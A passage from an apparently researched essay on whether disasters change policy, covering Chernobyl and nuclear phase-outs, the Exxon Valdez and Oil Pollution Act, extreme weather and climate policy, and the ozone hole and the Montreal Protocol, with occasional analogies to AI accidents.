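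Csereklyei estimates a coefficient of −0.82 for Chernobyl on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about 56% less new capacity under construction each year with the accident, or 127% more without it. She misreads this as 82% more without it. Adding a time trend shrinks the coefficient to −0.54, or about 42% less construction with the accident. These percentages deserve little weight, because at least half of her observations are years in which a country started nothing, and she had to add one megawatt to every observation to take logarithms.

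A more serious problem is how she chose the length of each accident's effect. She ran 30,504 regressions for each country, kept the combination of lengths that fitted best, and then used the same data to test whether the effects were significant. That makes a chance pattern look more convincing than it is. She acknowledges that some of the results are absurd, such as a lasting effect on China from a 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland. Still, the method found no worldwide effect for Three Mile Island, which is some reason to take the contrast with Chernobyl seriously.

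*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary paper, counts operating reactors in the 34 countries that had ever built one. After 1986 the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year, depending on the controls. The decline was 0.7 to 1.2 a year in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, and 0 to 0.3 in the others. Part of that gap arose because democracies had more growth to lose. They had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985 and had been adding them faster.

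Makarin and colleagues also point out that the number of American reactors kept rising after Three Mile Island and stopped rising after Chernobyl, which seems to shift the blame to Chernobyl. But hardly any reactors were ordered from 1978 on, and each took about a decade to build, so new ones would have stopped arriving in the late 1980s anyway. The best reply is in an earlier version of the paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, which attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Such delays could have affected half-built reactors immediately. Even so, a comparison of the years before and after 1986 also includes the effects of falling oil prices and slower growth in electricity demand.

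The paper's evidence on fossil-fuel interests is more original. The paper matches campaign donations from fossil-fuel companies to 37,203 congressional votes on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Members who received more of this money were less likely to vote for nuclear power only after Chernobyl, and the change came almost entirely on bills with close votes. The donations also increased after the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to raise other questions of public safety.

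Donors may have given more to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power, so this does not prove that money bought votes. But it is relevant to Korzekwa's uncertainty about whether memorable accidents change minds or just give arguments to people who already opposed the technology. Coal companies and miners had disliked nuclear power for decades, and Chernobyl seems to have made their case easier to win.

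Fear of another Chernobyl may have left democracies with fewer but more dangerous reactors. Demand for electricity kept growing after the slowdown, so these countries ran old reactors beyond their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues find that such plants have more accidents.

### The 72% and 90% figures

Writers who warn of an AI disaster sometimes quote two much larger numbers. A 2025 article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy, gives both without naming a study. It reports that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, and that countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl.

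The most likely source is *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann 2012), which analysed reactor construction in 129 countries from 1965 to 2000. According to its abstract, major accidents substantially reduce the probability of reactor construction, especially in democracies and in countries new to nuclear power. The abstract gives neither percentage. If the percentages come from this paper, the first no longer has its original meaning. A lower probability that a given country builds reactors is different from a fall in the number built worldwide, since a few large programmes can account for most construction.

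The 72% figure for Three Mile Island is doubtful for other reasons too. Csereklyei estimates that the accident's worldwide effect was close to zero. Construction starts had been falling worldwide since 1977, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 1979 would show a large decline even without the accident. The 90% figure for Chernobyl is at least in the same direction as the other studies' findings, but none of them supports such a precise number.

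Weeks after Fukushima, Fuhrmann used his database of nearly 75 accidents to argue in *Nuclear Inertia* (Fuhrmann, 2011) that it was premature to expect the disaster to cripple nuclear power.

### What the responses cost

The largest estimate of the harm comes from Makarin and colleagues, who calculate that the decline in nuclear construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, including 141 million in the United States. They warn against taking the figure literally. The economist Alex Tabarrok notes in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) that they assume Chernobyl kept 389 plants from being built, and he thinks the pollution index they use is on the high side.

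The number of plants is the weaker assumption. Multiplying the paper's simplest result, 0.301 fewer reactors per country per year, by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389 fewer reactors. That result doesn't control for income or each country's own trend, so it attributes the whole slowdown after 1986 to Chernobyl, including any part caused by cheap oil and weak demand. The Tony Blair Institute's estimate, reported in IET's *Nuclear clampdown after Chernobyl increased global carbon emissions by 6%*, has a similar weakness because it also depends on how many reactors the world would otherwise have built.

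The cost is easier to estimate for Germany, where the reactors already existed and their output is known. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied the closure of about half of German nuclear capacity after Fukushima. Their 2022 estimate, as cited by Makarin and colleagues, is that burning more fossil fuel cost society three to eight billion euros a year, largely through local air pollution. An earlier version of the study put the cost at about $12 billion a year and additional deaths at roughly 1,100 a year. The gap between the versions gives some idea of the uncertainty. The result depends on which power stations replaced the reactors, how deadly their pollution was, and what value one puts on a life.

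These figures leave out the accidents that closures may have prevented. Makarin and colleagues say they can't quantify that benefit rigorously, and it could be large. Chernobyl required more than 500,000 emergency and clean-up personnel and an estimated $68 billion, and it took up 22% of Belarus's national budget in 1991. The argument that Germany made a mistake therefore depends on its reactors having been much safer than Chernobyl's. Most experts accept that they were, but many German voters did not.

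### Which phase-outs have lasted

Several of the phase-outs proved easy to undo. Finland halted construction after Chernobyl but began a new reactor in 2005. Sweden's parliament voted in 2010 to allow replacements for old reactors. Japan began restarting reactors under new safety rules in 2015 and has since abandoned its plan to do without them. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025.

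Italy still has no nuclear plants, nearly four decades after its first referendum on nuclear power, though its cabinet approved a draft law in 2025 that would allow them again. Germany completed its phase-out in April 2023, when it closed its last three reactors, and Taiwan closed its last reactor in 2025. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* traces Taiwan's decision more to party competition than to any one accident, since opposition to reactors became part of the Democratic Progressive Party's identity when authoritarian rule ended.

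Another shock has since pushed policy back toward nuclear power. In 2026 the war with Iran closed a waterway that had carried a fifth of the world's oil and gas, and GZERO Media (2026) reported that dozens of countries were turning to nuclear to fill the gap. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake", according to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026). China, which had paused only briefly after Fukushima, was by then operating 61 reactors and building nearly 40 more.

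Governments can repeal a phase-out more easily than they can reverse its physical effects. Japan could restart reactors because it had kept many of them intact, and by April 2026 Taiwan was considering reopening one of its own. Germany is dismantling its plants, so a German government that wanted nuclear power again would probably have to build new ones.

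## Oil spills, extreme weather and fossil fuels

Reactor accidents led several governments to ask whether they should have nuclear power at all. Oil spills have led governments to make tankers and drilling rigs safer, but rarely to ask how much oil people should burn. The best-known example is the wreck of the Exxon Valdez in 1989, which people usually credit with prompting a major American law.

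### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on August 18, 1990. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a journal article on the law, describes it as part of an old pattern in which Congress needs a crisis before it acts.

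But Representative Walter Jones introduced the bill on March 16, eight days before the spill, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from NOAA, the federal agency for the oceans and atmosphere. Congress had debated comprehensive oil-spill bills since the mid-1970s without agreeing on one. In 1986 it created a trust fund to pay for spills, but NOAA notes that it didn't authorise the fund's use until the 1990 act. Double hulls were an old idea too. In the 1970s the United States tried and failed to persuade other countries to require double bottoms on tankers.

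Few of the proposals therefore came from the spill, but it probably persuaded legislators to vote for them. After more than a decade of failed attempts, the House passed its bill by 375 to 5 within eight months of the accident.

The act required new tankers to have double hulls and set dates for single-hulled ones to leave American waters. It raised the limit on a large tanker's liability from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, and removed the limit in cases of gross negligence. Owners had to prepare plans for a worst-case spill. Some provisions addressed specific details of the accident. Tankers in Prince William Sound needed tug escorts, and the Coast Guard had to check sailors' driving records for drink and drug offences, because the captain had been drinking that evening. Another clause effectively banned the Exxon Valdez from the sound by excluding any tanker that had spilled more than a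 million gallons since March 22, 1989.

Lawmakers agreed that a law was needed but not on what it should contain. The Senate and House passed different bills in 1989, and the committee reconciling them got stuck. In June 1990, The Texas Observer (1990) blamed the deadlock on two provisions. Oil interests opposed the double-hull requirement and wanted the federal law to override state laws that imposed stricter liability. They lost on both points. The final act required double hulls, and *U.S. OIL SPILL LAW TO CAUSE GROWING TANKER PROBLEM* (Price, 1991) explained to the industry that the act left the state laws in force.

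More spills may have broken the deadlock. Moorman and Stone, in *INTRODUCING THE OIL POLLUTION ACT OF 1990*, partly credit the unanimous final vote to spills from three ships off Rhode Island, Delaware and Texas within about a day in June 1989. But those spills came more than a year before the vote. In June 1990, Crow (1990), in *WATCHING WASHINGTON FRESH SPILLS MAY PROD LAWMAKERS*, suggested that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push Congress to act, which fits the timing better. The Galveston accident, a fire on the Mega Borg, released about 5 million gallons. Both chambers approved the bill within two months.

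The law took nearly seventeen months to pass, even though a bill was ready when the ship hit the reef, whereas the Patriot Act took weeks. Having a bill ready evidently doesn't guarantee a quick law when an organised industry objects to parts of it.

### Did the law reduce spills?

Vessels spilled less oil in American waters between 1991 and 1995 than in earlier five-year periods, and no tanker or barge spilled more than a million gallons. The National Research Council's expert review, *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), found that the double-hull rule could not have caused this improvement. No single-hulled ship had to be retired until 1995, and the related rules on operating older tankers were not final until 1996 and 1997.

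The committee instead credited several earlier changes, including the new liability, tougher inspections by ports and oil companies, and owners' growing awareness of what a spill could cost them. This is a judgement, since the committee lacked the data to separate the causes. Five years is also a short time to judge very large spills, because they are rare and one can dominate a decade's total.

Congress required tankers to have double hulls without making sure that the design rules suited them. Double hulls should help when a ship runs aground. Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* cites a Coast Guard estimate that a double hull would have cut the Exxon Valdez spill by up to 60%. But the National Research Council found that some new double-hulled tankers, built without a lengthwise wall dividing their cargo tanks, would on average spill about twice as much as those with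 better-divided tanks. Some could also become unstable while loading.

International regulations soon required double hulls too, and the committee expected nearly every tanker in the world to have one by about 2020. The act is still in force, but that is weak evidence of policy lock-in because the original danger remains. The same is true of the safety measures that followed Three Mile Island.

### Santa Barbara and Deepwater Horizon

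Two other American spills had quite different results. In January 1969, a well blew out under a Union Oil platform off Santa Barbara, California, and released more than 3 million gallons of oil. Within fifteen months, Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and a water-quality law that made polluters pay to clean up oil.

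It is hard to say how much the spill contributed to either. Congress had been working on oil liability since the tanker Torrey Canyon broke up off Cornwall in 1967, and the environmental movement was already growing fast. The link is clearer in California, which stopped granting offshore leases in state waters in 1969 and has granted none since. This is about as close as an American spill has come to limiting oil production, though companies with existing leases kept pumping.

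In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers in the Gulf of Mexico, and the well leaked for 87 days. A federal court later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, or about 134 million gallons, twelve times as much as the Exxon Valdez lost. The Interior Department halted deepwater drilling until October and tightened its rules on well design. It also broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had both collected revenue from drilling and regulated its safety.

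Congress did much less. In July 2010 the House passed a bill to remove the $75 million cap on an offshore operator's liability for damages, but the Senate never voted on it. The main statute passed in response to the disaster, in 2012, sent most of the civil penalties to the Gulf states. The agency's reforms were easier to undo than a statute would have been. It issued a stricter rule on well control in 2016 and loosened it in 2019, under a new president.

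Mulkern (2010) pointed out in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* that the 1990 act took well over a year to pass, even though both parties, the industry and environmental groups agreed that the country needed a law. Congress had less agreement and less time in 2010. If a new bill had also taken seventeen months from the accident, it would have passed in September 2011, long after the Republicans had won the House. The Interior Department could also act without Congress, because it already regulated drilling.

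The Oil Pollution Act probably reduced the pressure for another law. It already made BP, the well's operator, responsible for the clean-up, and BP agreed to pay claims above the Act's liability cap. Similarly, the treaties written after Chernobyl were already in place when the Fukushima accident happened. Laws passed after one disaster can leave less to fix after the next, though with so few cases the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

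### The oil that reached port

The Exxon Valdez was carrying about 53 million gallons of oil. Salvage crews pumped the roughly 42 million gallons that had not spilled into other ships, and that oil was later refined and burned as intended. The Oil Pollution Act aimed to help more cargoes arrive safely, but it did nothing about the carbon dioxide released when the oil was burned.

The act did make oil slightly more expensive. The National Research Council estimated that replacing the world's single-hulled tankers would cost an extra $30 billion over twenty years, or about 10 cents a barrel. That was a tenth of the cost of shipping, which was 5 to 10% of the delivered cost of oil, so the price would rise by 1% at most. Americans used about 17 million barrels a day in 1989 and more than 20 million in 2019.

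This outcome makes sense. Pictures of oiled birds showed that tankers were unsafe, and a stronger hull was an obvious remedy. The pictures gave people no new reason to believe in global warming. Public concern about the climate was rising at about the same time, but AI Impacts considers this mostly unrelated to the spill.

The Deepwater Horizon spill may even have hurt climate policy. The senators drafting a bill to limit carbon emissions in 2010 hoped to win votes by offering more offshore drilling. The spill made that offer much harder to defend, and Senate leaders gave up on the bill in July. The bill had already been short of votes, so the spill was at most one cause of its failure.

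### Hansen's testimony

The most famous American warning about climate change came nine months before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. On June 23, 1988, a very hot day in Washington during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the warming of the world was not a chance fluctuation. He also said the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. His testimony was front-page news.

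Hansen said greenhouse gases made such hot summers more likely, but he was careful not to blame them for that particular one. The heat still helped reporters and senators picture what he meant, much as *The China Syndrome* had helped people picture reactor accidents.

Governments responded with more research and negotiation. They set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later that year, after several years of preparation, and in 1992 they agreed a framework treaty with no binding limits on emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. In 2026, the environmental economics magazine Resources still listed carbon prices among the policies that the federal government had failed to adopt. Hansen's testimony drew attention to the problem when nobody had a remedy that was both effective and politically acceptable, so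 in Kingdon's terms the problem stream was ready long before the policy and politics streams.

### Does extreme weather change people's minds?

Many activists and scientists have expected worsening floods and heatwaves to raise public concern and demand for action in a way the testimony could not. AI Impacts cites a 2019 paper by Magnus Bergquist, Andreas Nilsson and Wesley Schultz, who questioned people in Florida around the time of Hurricane Irma and found that living through it increased their concern about climate change. But a 2019 review by Peter Howe, a geographer at Utah State University, and his colleagues found that many of the 73 studies it covered reported no effect.

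Howe told Grossmann (2023), in *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*, that the confusion arises partly because many studies rely on people's own reports of extreme weather. People who already worry about the climate are more likely to report it. Unusual heat does seem to raise concern, but only briefly.

People may also react in ways that make the problem worse. Howe and his colleagues compared Californians who lost power in 2019, when utilities shut down lines to prevent wildfires, with similar people who kept it. Those who lost power were more likely to plan to buy a petrol generator and less likely to plan to buy an electric car. Their views on climate policy did not change.

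The largest recent study suggests that climate shocks make people slightly more concerned about climate change. *Experience and self-interest* (Gazmararian and Milner, 2026) matched survey answers from 148,712 people in 137 countries with local weather records. When a climate shock was one standard deviation larger, people were 0.54 percentage points more likely to name climate change as a top risk in their daily lives. The effect appeared only in places where economic models predict severe damage from warming, and it was strongest in democracies.

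They also surveyed the same 9,500 American adults in 2010, 2012 and 2014. This is a better test because it compares the same people before and after a shock. Extreme heat raised support for climate policy by 2 points and wildfires raised it by 4, again only in vulnerable places. The change lasted up to two years, longer than Howe's account suggests.

Attribution means showing the public and policymakers convincingly what caused a harm. This was easy for the Exxon Valdez oil spill but is much harder for a flood. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. For five of seven kinds of extreme weather, people in countries with greater exposure were no more likely to support climate policies. The associations for the other two, wildfires and heavy rain, disappeared under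 further checks. Support was consistently higher among people who attributed extreme weather to climate change.

Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that supporting climate policy may make people quicker to blame climate change for extreme weather, rather than the reverse. Better explanations of the weather would therefore not necessarily win support for climate policy. The researchers also measured exposure by country, so they could not tell whether any particular respondent had been through a disaster.

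### Does it change policy?

Rowan (2022), in *Extreme weather and climate policy*, used data from 1990 to 2018 to test whether unusual temperatures and natural disasters led governments to adopt measures to cut emissions. He told Grossmann that he had tried ten or eleven outcomes, including the number of climate laws, the share of emissions covered by a carbon price, the level of that price, and treaty ratification. He found no consistent effect on any of them, and no difference between democracies and autocracies or between rich and poor countries.

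This is strong evidence against the idea that governments pass climate laws because of their own bad weather. It is weaker evidence on whether disasters matter at all. If a hurricane in one country alarms people everywhere, comparing countries that did and didn't have one will miss the effect. Rowan himself says that climate policy has advanced worldwide, but that the advances don't match when and where the weather was worst.

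Politicians' behaviour helps explain his result. Stoetzer, Klüver and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Weather Events Do Not Increase Political Parties' Environmental Attention*, analysed more than 260,000 press releases from European parties. Valentim (2025), a co-author of the study, reports in *Do politicians pay more attention to climate change in the aftermath of extreme weather events?* that only Green parties gave the environment more attention after deadly weather, and that the increase was gone within a week. Other parties discussed the disasters as a matter of emergency relief and rebuilding. An effect would be more likely here than elsewhere, because the events were severe and voters in these countries have heard about climate change for decades.

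However, *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Global Warming* (2024) studied laws to cut emissions in 155 countries from 1990 to 2020 and found that governments did respond to disasters in the countries where future climate damage would be greatest. Rowan may have missed this by averaging over countries with very different amounts to lose. But many of the most vulnerable countries are poor and emit little, so their laws can do little to slow global warming.

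*The Impact of Climate Disasters on Climate Action* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2025) even finds that disasters reduce climate legislation. It compares Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, which had exceptional numbers of disasters in 1990, with the rest of Western Europe. Over the next decade, the four countries passed about 0.3 fewer climate laws each. Galanis and colleagues suggest that rebuilding and flood defences may have used up money and attention.

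That result deserves little weight because it rests on four countries and a handful of laws. The count behind it also includes no such law in any of the four before 1997, yet Finland and the Netherlands introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and Denmark did in 1992. These taxes were among the first in the world, so the count evidently misses some of the most important climate policies of the period.

### Carbon lock-in

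By 1988 people had been building their economies around fossil fuels for more than a century, so even a very alarming event would have faced an obstacle that reactor accidents did not. In 2000 the management scholar Gregory Unruh called this dependence carbon lock-in. As more people bought cars, more filling stations opened, which made cars more useful. Governments built roads and paid for them with fuel taxes, and families moved to suburbs that they could reach only by driving. Each step made oil cheaper or more convenient, which made it harder for other energy sources to compete.

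Political interests added to the economic reasons for keeping fossil fuels. A coal plant can run for forty years or more, so its owners lose a great deal if a new rule closes it early. Workers, towns and finance ministries also depend on the plant's income. The coal companies and mining unions that used Chernobyl against nuclear power had a far larger business of their own to defend.

Carbon lock-in protects a technology from new rules, which is almost the reverse of policy lock-in, where old rules persist. Nuclear power had less of this protection, partly because of when its accidents happened. At the time of Three Mile Island in 1979, reactors supplied only about a tenth of American electricity, and utilities could burn coal instead. France depended far more on its reactors by the time of Chernobyl in 1986, and it kept them. Businesses are now adopting AI quickly while there are still few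 rules for it, so the effect of an AI accident on policy may also depend on how much they rely on AI when it happens.

Lock-in makes changing course harder, but not impossible. Britain opened one of the world's first public coal-fired power stations in 1882 and closed its last one in September 2024. Carbon prices, limits on air pollution, cheap gas and the growth of wind power account for most of that change, which took decades and was not prompted by a disaster like the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

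## The Antarctic ozone hole and the phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were far easier to give up than coal. These synthetic chemicals are neither flammable nor toxic, and from the 1930s companies found uses for them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. But they were a small part of the world economy, and five firms in four countries dominated their production. The world has now almost stopped making them. Many people credit the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, two years before governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs.

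The order of events matters here, because some of the policies that people attribute to the hole are older than its discovery.

| Date | Event | Evidence of ozone loss at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish their hypothesis that CFCs threaten the ozone layer | Theory only |
| March 1978 | American agencies ban CFCs from most spray cans | Theory only |
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention | Theory only |
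| May 1985 | British scientists publish the discovery of the ozone hole | Large seasonal loss over Antarctica, cause unknown |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | Large seasonal loss over Antarctica, cause still unproven |
| March 1988 | An international panel reports on the losses, and DuPont says it will stop making CFCs | Losses over the northern hemisphere too, with strong evidence against CFCs |
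| June 1990 | Governments meeting in London agree to phase out CFCs completely | CFCs accepted as the main cause |

### A ban based on a hypothesis

Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where some kinds last for more than a century. Molina and Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, concluded that radiation there would eventually split the molecules and release chlorine. Two other scientists had suggested a year earlier that free chlorine could set off a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for decades. The two ideas together were alarming because the ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, but nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

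American consumers turned away from CFC sprays before their government regulated them. The Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) shows emissions from aerosols falling from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, or by roughly 40%. Richard Benedick, who later led the American negotiators on ozone, writes that the market collapsed before there was any regulation, which is a little strong. But the ban was cheaper for many manufacturers to accept because they had already switched to pumps or other gases.

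In 1977, Congress let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency didn't have to prove that CFCs had done harm. In March 1978, the EPA and two other agencies banned "non-essential" CFC sprays, such as deodorants and hair sprays, but exempted a few products, including some inhaled medicines. The United States had been using almost half of the world's CFC supply. According to the Federal Register (1993), the ban eliminated nearly half of US consumption.

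The United States therefore restricted a profitable chemical four years after a scientific paper, although there had been no accident or measured damage. This is a good counterexample to the idea that governments act only after something has gone wrong. But the hypothesis led to little further regulation. The EPA had expected to decide in 1979 whether to control refrigerants and other uses, yet the next federal limits came only with the Montreal Protocol. The science had also become less certain. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* recounts that a 1982 National Academy of Sciences report suggested the threat was smaller than scientists had thought, and that opponents of regulation in Congress seized on it.

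### Vienna came before the hole

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had meanwhile decided in 1981 to draft an international convention. Thirty-six states sent delegates to Vienna, where they adopted the text on March 22, 1985. UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) commits its members to do research, share information and take "appropriate measures", but sets no limit on CFCs.

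The delegates had wanted a separate protocol on CFCs, but the working group had not finished drafting one. In a resolution, the delegates told UNEP to continue the work and authorised a conference to adopt the protocol, "if possible in 1987".

About eight weeks later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in *Nature* that early spring ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed so implausible. Data from American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the drop because programmers had set the computers to reject readings that far below the models' predictions.

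AI Impacts' list of warning signs mistakenly gives the Vienna Convention as a result of the ozone hole, but the convention came first. In their resolution, the delegates mentioned only the "possibility" that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer and did not mention Antarctica. They had already planned the Montreal conference and chosen its year. If the hole influenced the protocol, it did so by changing what governments were willing to sign at a meeting they already intended to hold.

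### Did the hole change the protocol?

The usual view is that the discovery of the ozone hole helped bring about the Montreal Protocol. Jehn (2026) writes that countries remained reluctant until the discovery, which created a sense of urgency and helped to get the protocol started. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, offers a plausible explanation of how. People had pictured the ozone layer as a fabric slowly wearing thin, but from 1986 they pictured a hole, which sounded much more urgent. The discovery also got policymakers' attention partly because nobody had expected it.

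In his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) recalls that most scientists at the time regarded the hole as an anomaly, because it didn't fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the few readings of ultraviolet light at ground level had gone down. He concludes that the treaty "was not a response to harmful developments or events". His testimony doesn't go as far as the claim, sometimes attributed to him, that negotiators kept the hole out of the talks.

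Benedick was there, so his account of what delegates argued about deserves a lot of weight, but he is a less reliable guide to why their governments had become more willing to agree. Ministers can worry about a subject that their diplomats leave out of formal arguments, and Benedick himself calls the hole "alarming". He also wanted to persuade the Senate that governments should act on good science before the damage appears. The case for the hole's influence has a weakness too, because much of it rests on the discovery having come before the treaty.

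Britain's behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ozone hole drove the agreement. British scientists had discovered the hole, but their government was one of the firmest opponents of controls until after Montreal. According to Benedick, the government stopped funding the Antarctic research, for what he considers obvious political motives, and the American chemical manufacturers' association paid for it instead. The European Community relied heavily on its chemical companies for data and arguments. During the talks, the Americans came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

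The Vienna timetable can't explain everything either. In March 1985 governments could not agree on any limit for CFCs, but thirty months later they agreed to halve them. In between, scientists reported the hole, about 150 researchers produced a scientific assessment of nearly 1,100 pages, and American manufacturers changed their minds. These developments came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed. The hole probably helped to secure deep cuts by keeping ozone in the news, but there is no good evidence that the protocol would have failed without it.

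The ozone hole's influence is easier to see after the signing of the Montreal Protocol. While diplomats were finishing the text in Montreal, scientists were flying a converted U-2 spy plane through the stratosphere over Antarctica. About two weeks after the signing, they announced that they had found high levels of chlorine and the deepest seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986.

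Benedick says these findings implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", but Grundmann says the panel agreed on the worldwide decline but not on its causes. The evidence against CFCs was stronger over Antarctica than elsewhere, which may explain much of the disagreement.

The panel's report convinced DuPont, the largest CFC producer. Early that March, its chairman had told senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, within days of the report, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. This fast reversal is better evidence of cause and effect than anything linking the hole to the 1987 signing. DuPont changed its position because of a firm explanation of the damage as well as the damage itself.

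### DuPont's interest in a treaty

In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on the growth of CFC emissions, which broke the industry's united opposition. That September the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, also accepted international controls. Formal negotiations didn't open until December.

Competition with Europe was one reason American producers wanted any further regulation to apply to everyone. They had lost much of their aerosol business to the 1978 ban, while their European rivals kept selling CFCs for aerosols.

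Another reason was that DuPont expected to do well in the market for substitutes. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that the company spent about $70 million looking for them in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986. DuPont then committed more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989, the largest effort in the industry. Dialogue Earth quotes the head of DuPont's Freon division in 1988 on the "opportunity for a billion-pound market".

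These substitutes were less ready in 1987 than The Option Space suggests. It argues that the hole led to a treaty only because almost everything else was already in place, including profitable alternatives from DuPont. Spray cans did have cheap alternatives, but Falkner writes that in 1988, a year after the signing, observers did not expect producers to make HFC-134a, the leading new refrigerant, on a commercial scale before 1993. In 1987 DuPont had a head start in research. It needed a treaty to create demand for products that would cost more than CFCs, and governments needed some confidence that the products would arrive.

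Replacements for CFCs arrived early. DuPont announced in 1989 that it would begin producing HFC-134a by the end of 1990. Benedick argues that this happened because the Montreal Protocol showed companies that the CFC market would shrink and that research into replacements would be profitable. Telecommunications and electronics companies developed some of the replacements themselves. AT&T, for example, helped to develop a solvent from citrus fruit that could clean circuit boards.

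### The American cost-benefit estimates

The United States also had an unusually strong economic case for a treaty. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites EPA estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, in 1985 dollars. By the same estimates, making the cuts alone would cost the United States as much and still bring it $1,373 billion in benefits.

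Most of the benefit was better health. The projections put skin cancer deaths by 2165 at more than five million without controls and 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. Cataract cases would drop from over 25 million to two million.

The EPA's estimate of the benefits depends on forecasts of cancers 180 years ahead, which nobody can make with much confidence. It also depends on a low discount rate, which gives harm in the distant future more weight than economists usually give it. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the cuts would still have been worthwhile for the United States without any other country joining. This largely removed the usual obstacle to environmental treaties, which is that each country would rather let the others pay.

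People disagree about whether these estimates changed the government's mind. Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks they mattered most. The White House budget office opposed strong controls and the EPA favoured them. In his account, the dispute ended when the President's Council of Economic Advisers found that the costs were lower and the benefits higher than expected. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, rejects this and credits a coalition of scientists and officials at the EPA, NASA, the State Department and UNEP, which he says won despite long resistance from Reagan's White House.

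Benedick's testimony gives some support to both. Late in the talks, opponents in the administration tried to weaken the American position and remove him as chief negotiator. They argued that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Congress and the press ridiculed them, and Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls. The estimates may well have made that decision easier, but they weren't why the officials who argued for controls were committed to them. The EPA document that Sunstein cites is from 1988, so its published figures came too late to settle an argument in 1987.

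Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà vu* argues that the danger was less serious than scientists claimed and that compliance has been expensive. It was published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much environmental regulation. Replacing equipment did cost money, but Sunstein and Benedick both report that the total was lower than forecast. The benefits were estimated at 170 times the costs, so even a modest overrun would hardly matter.

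### How the treaty worked

The Americans asked for a 95% cut in CFCs and the Europeans offered a freeze. They agreed to halve production and consumption from 1986 levels by 1998. The protocol also imposed a freeze from 1992 on halons, related chemicals used to put out fires. It covered eight substances in all.

Countries that stayed out of the protocol could have undermined it by making CFCs cheaply for everyone else. It therefore required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and allowed later restrictions on products that contained them. A country that refused to join would lose access to most of the market, and would lose more as other countries joined. The talks involved so much trade policy that an American trade official was responsible for the articles on controls, trade and developing countries, according to his oral history from ADST, which records diplomats' recollections.

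Poorer countries had contributed little to the problem and were just starting to buy refrigerators. An Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years before they had to make cuts and let them increase their use up to a limit in the meantime. India and China were not satisfied and joined only after the 1990 London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, which started with about $240 million to pay for the switch. The fund explains why the treaty became nearly universal, but not why governments signed in 1987, three years before the fund existed.

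The most important feature of the treaty's design was that governments expected to change it. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists regularly review the evidence, and the members then decide whether to tighten the limits. They can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers without asking every national parliament to ratify the change, but adding new chemicals requires ratification. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) calls this approach "start and strengthen".

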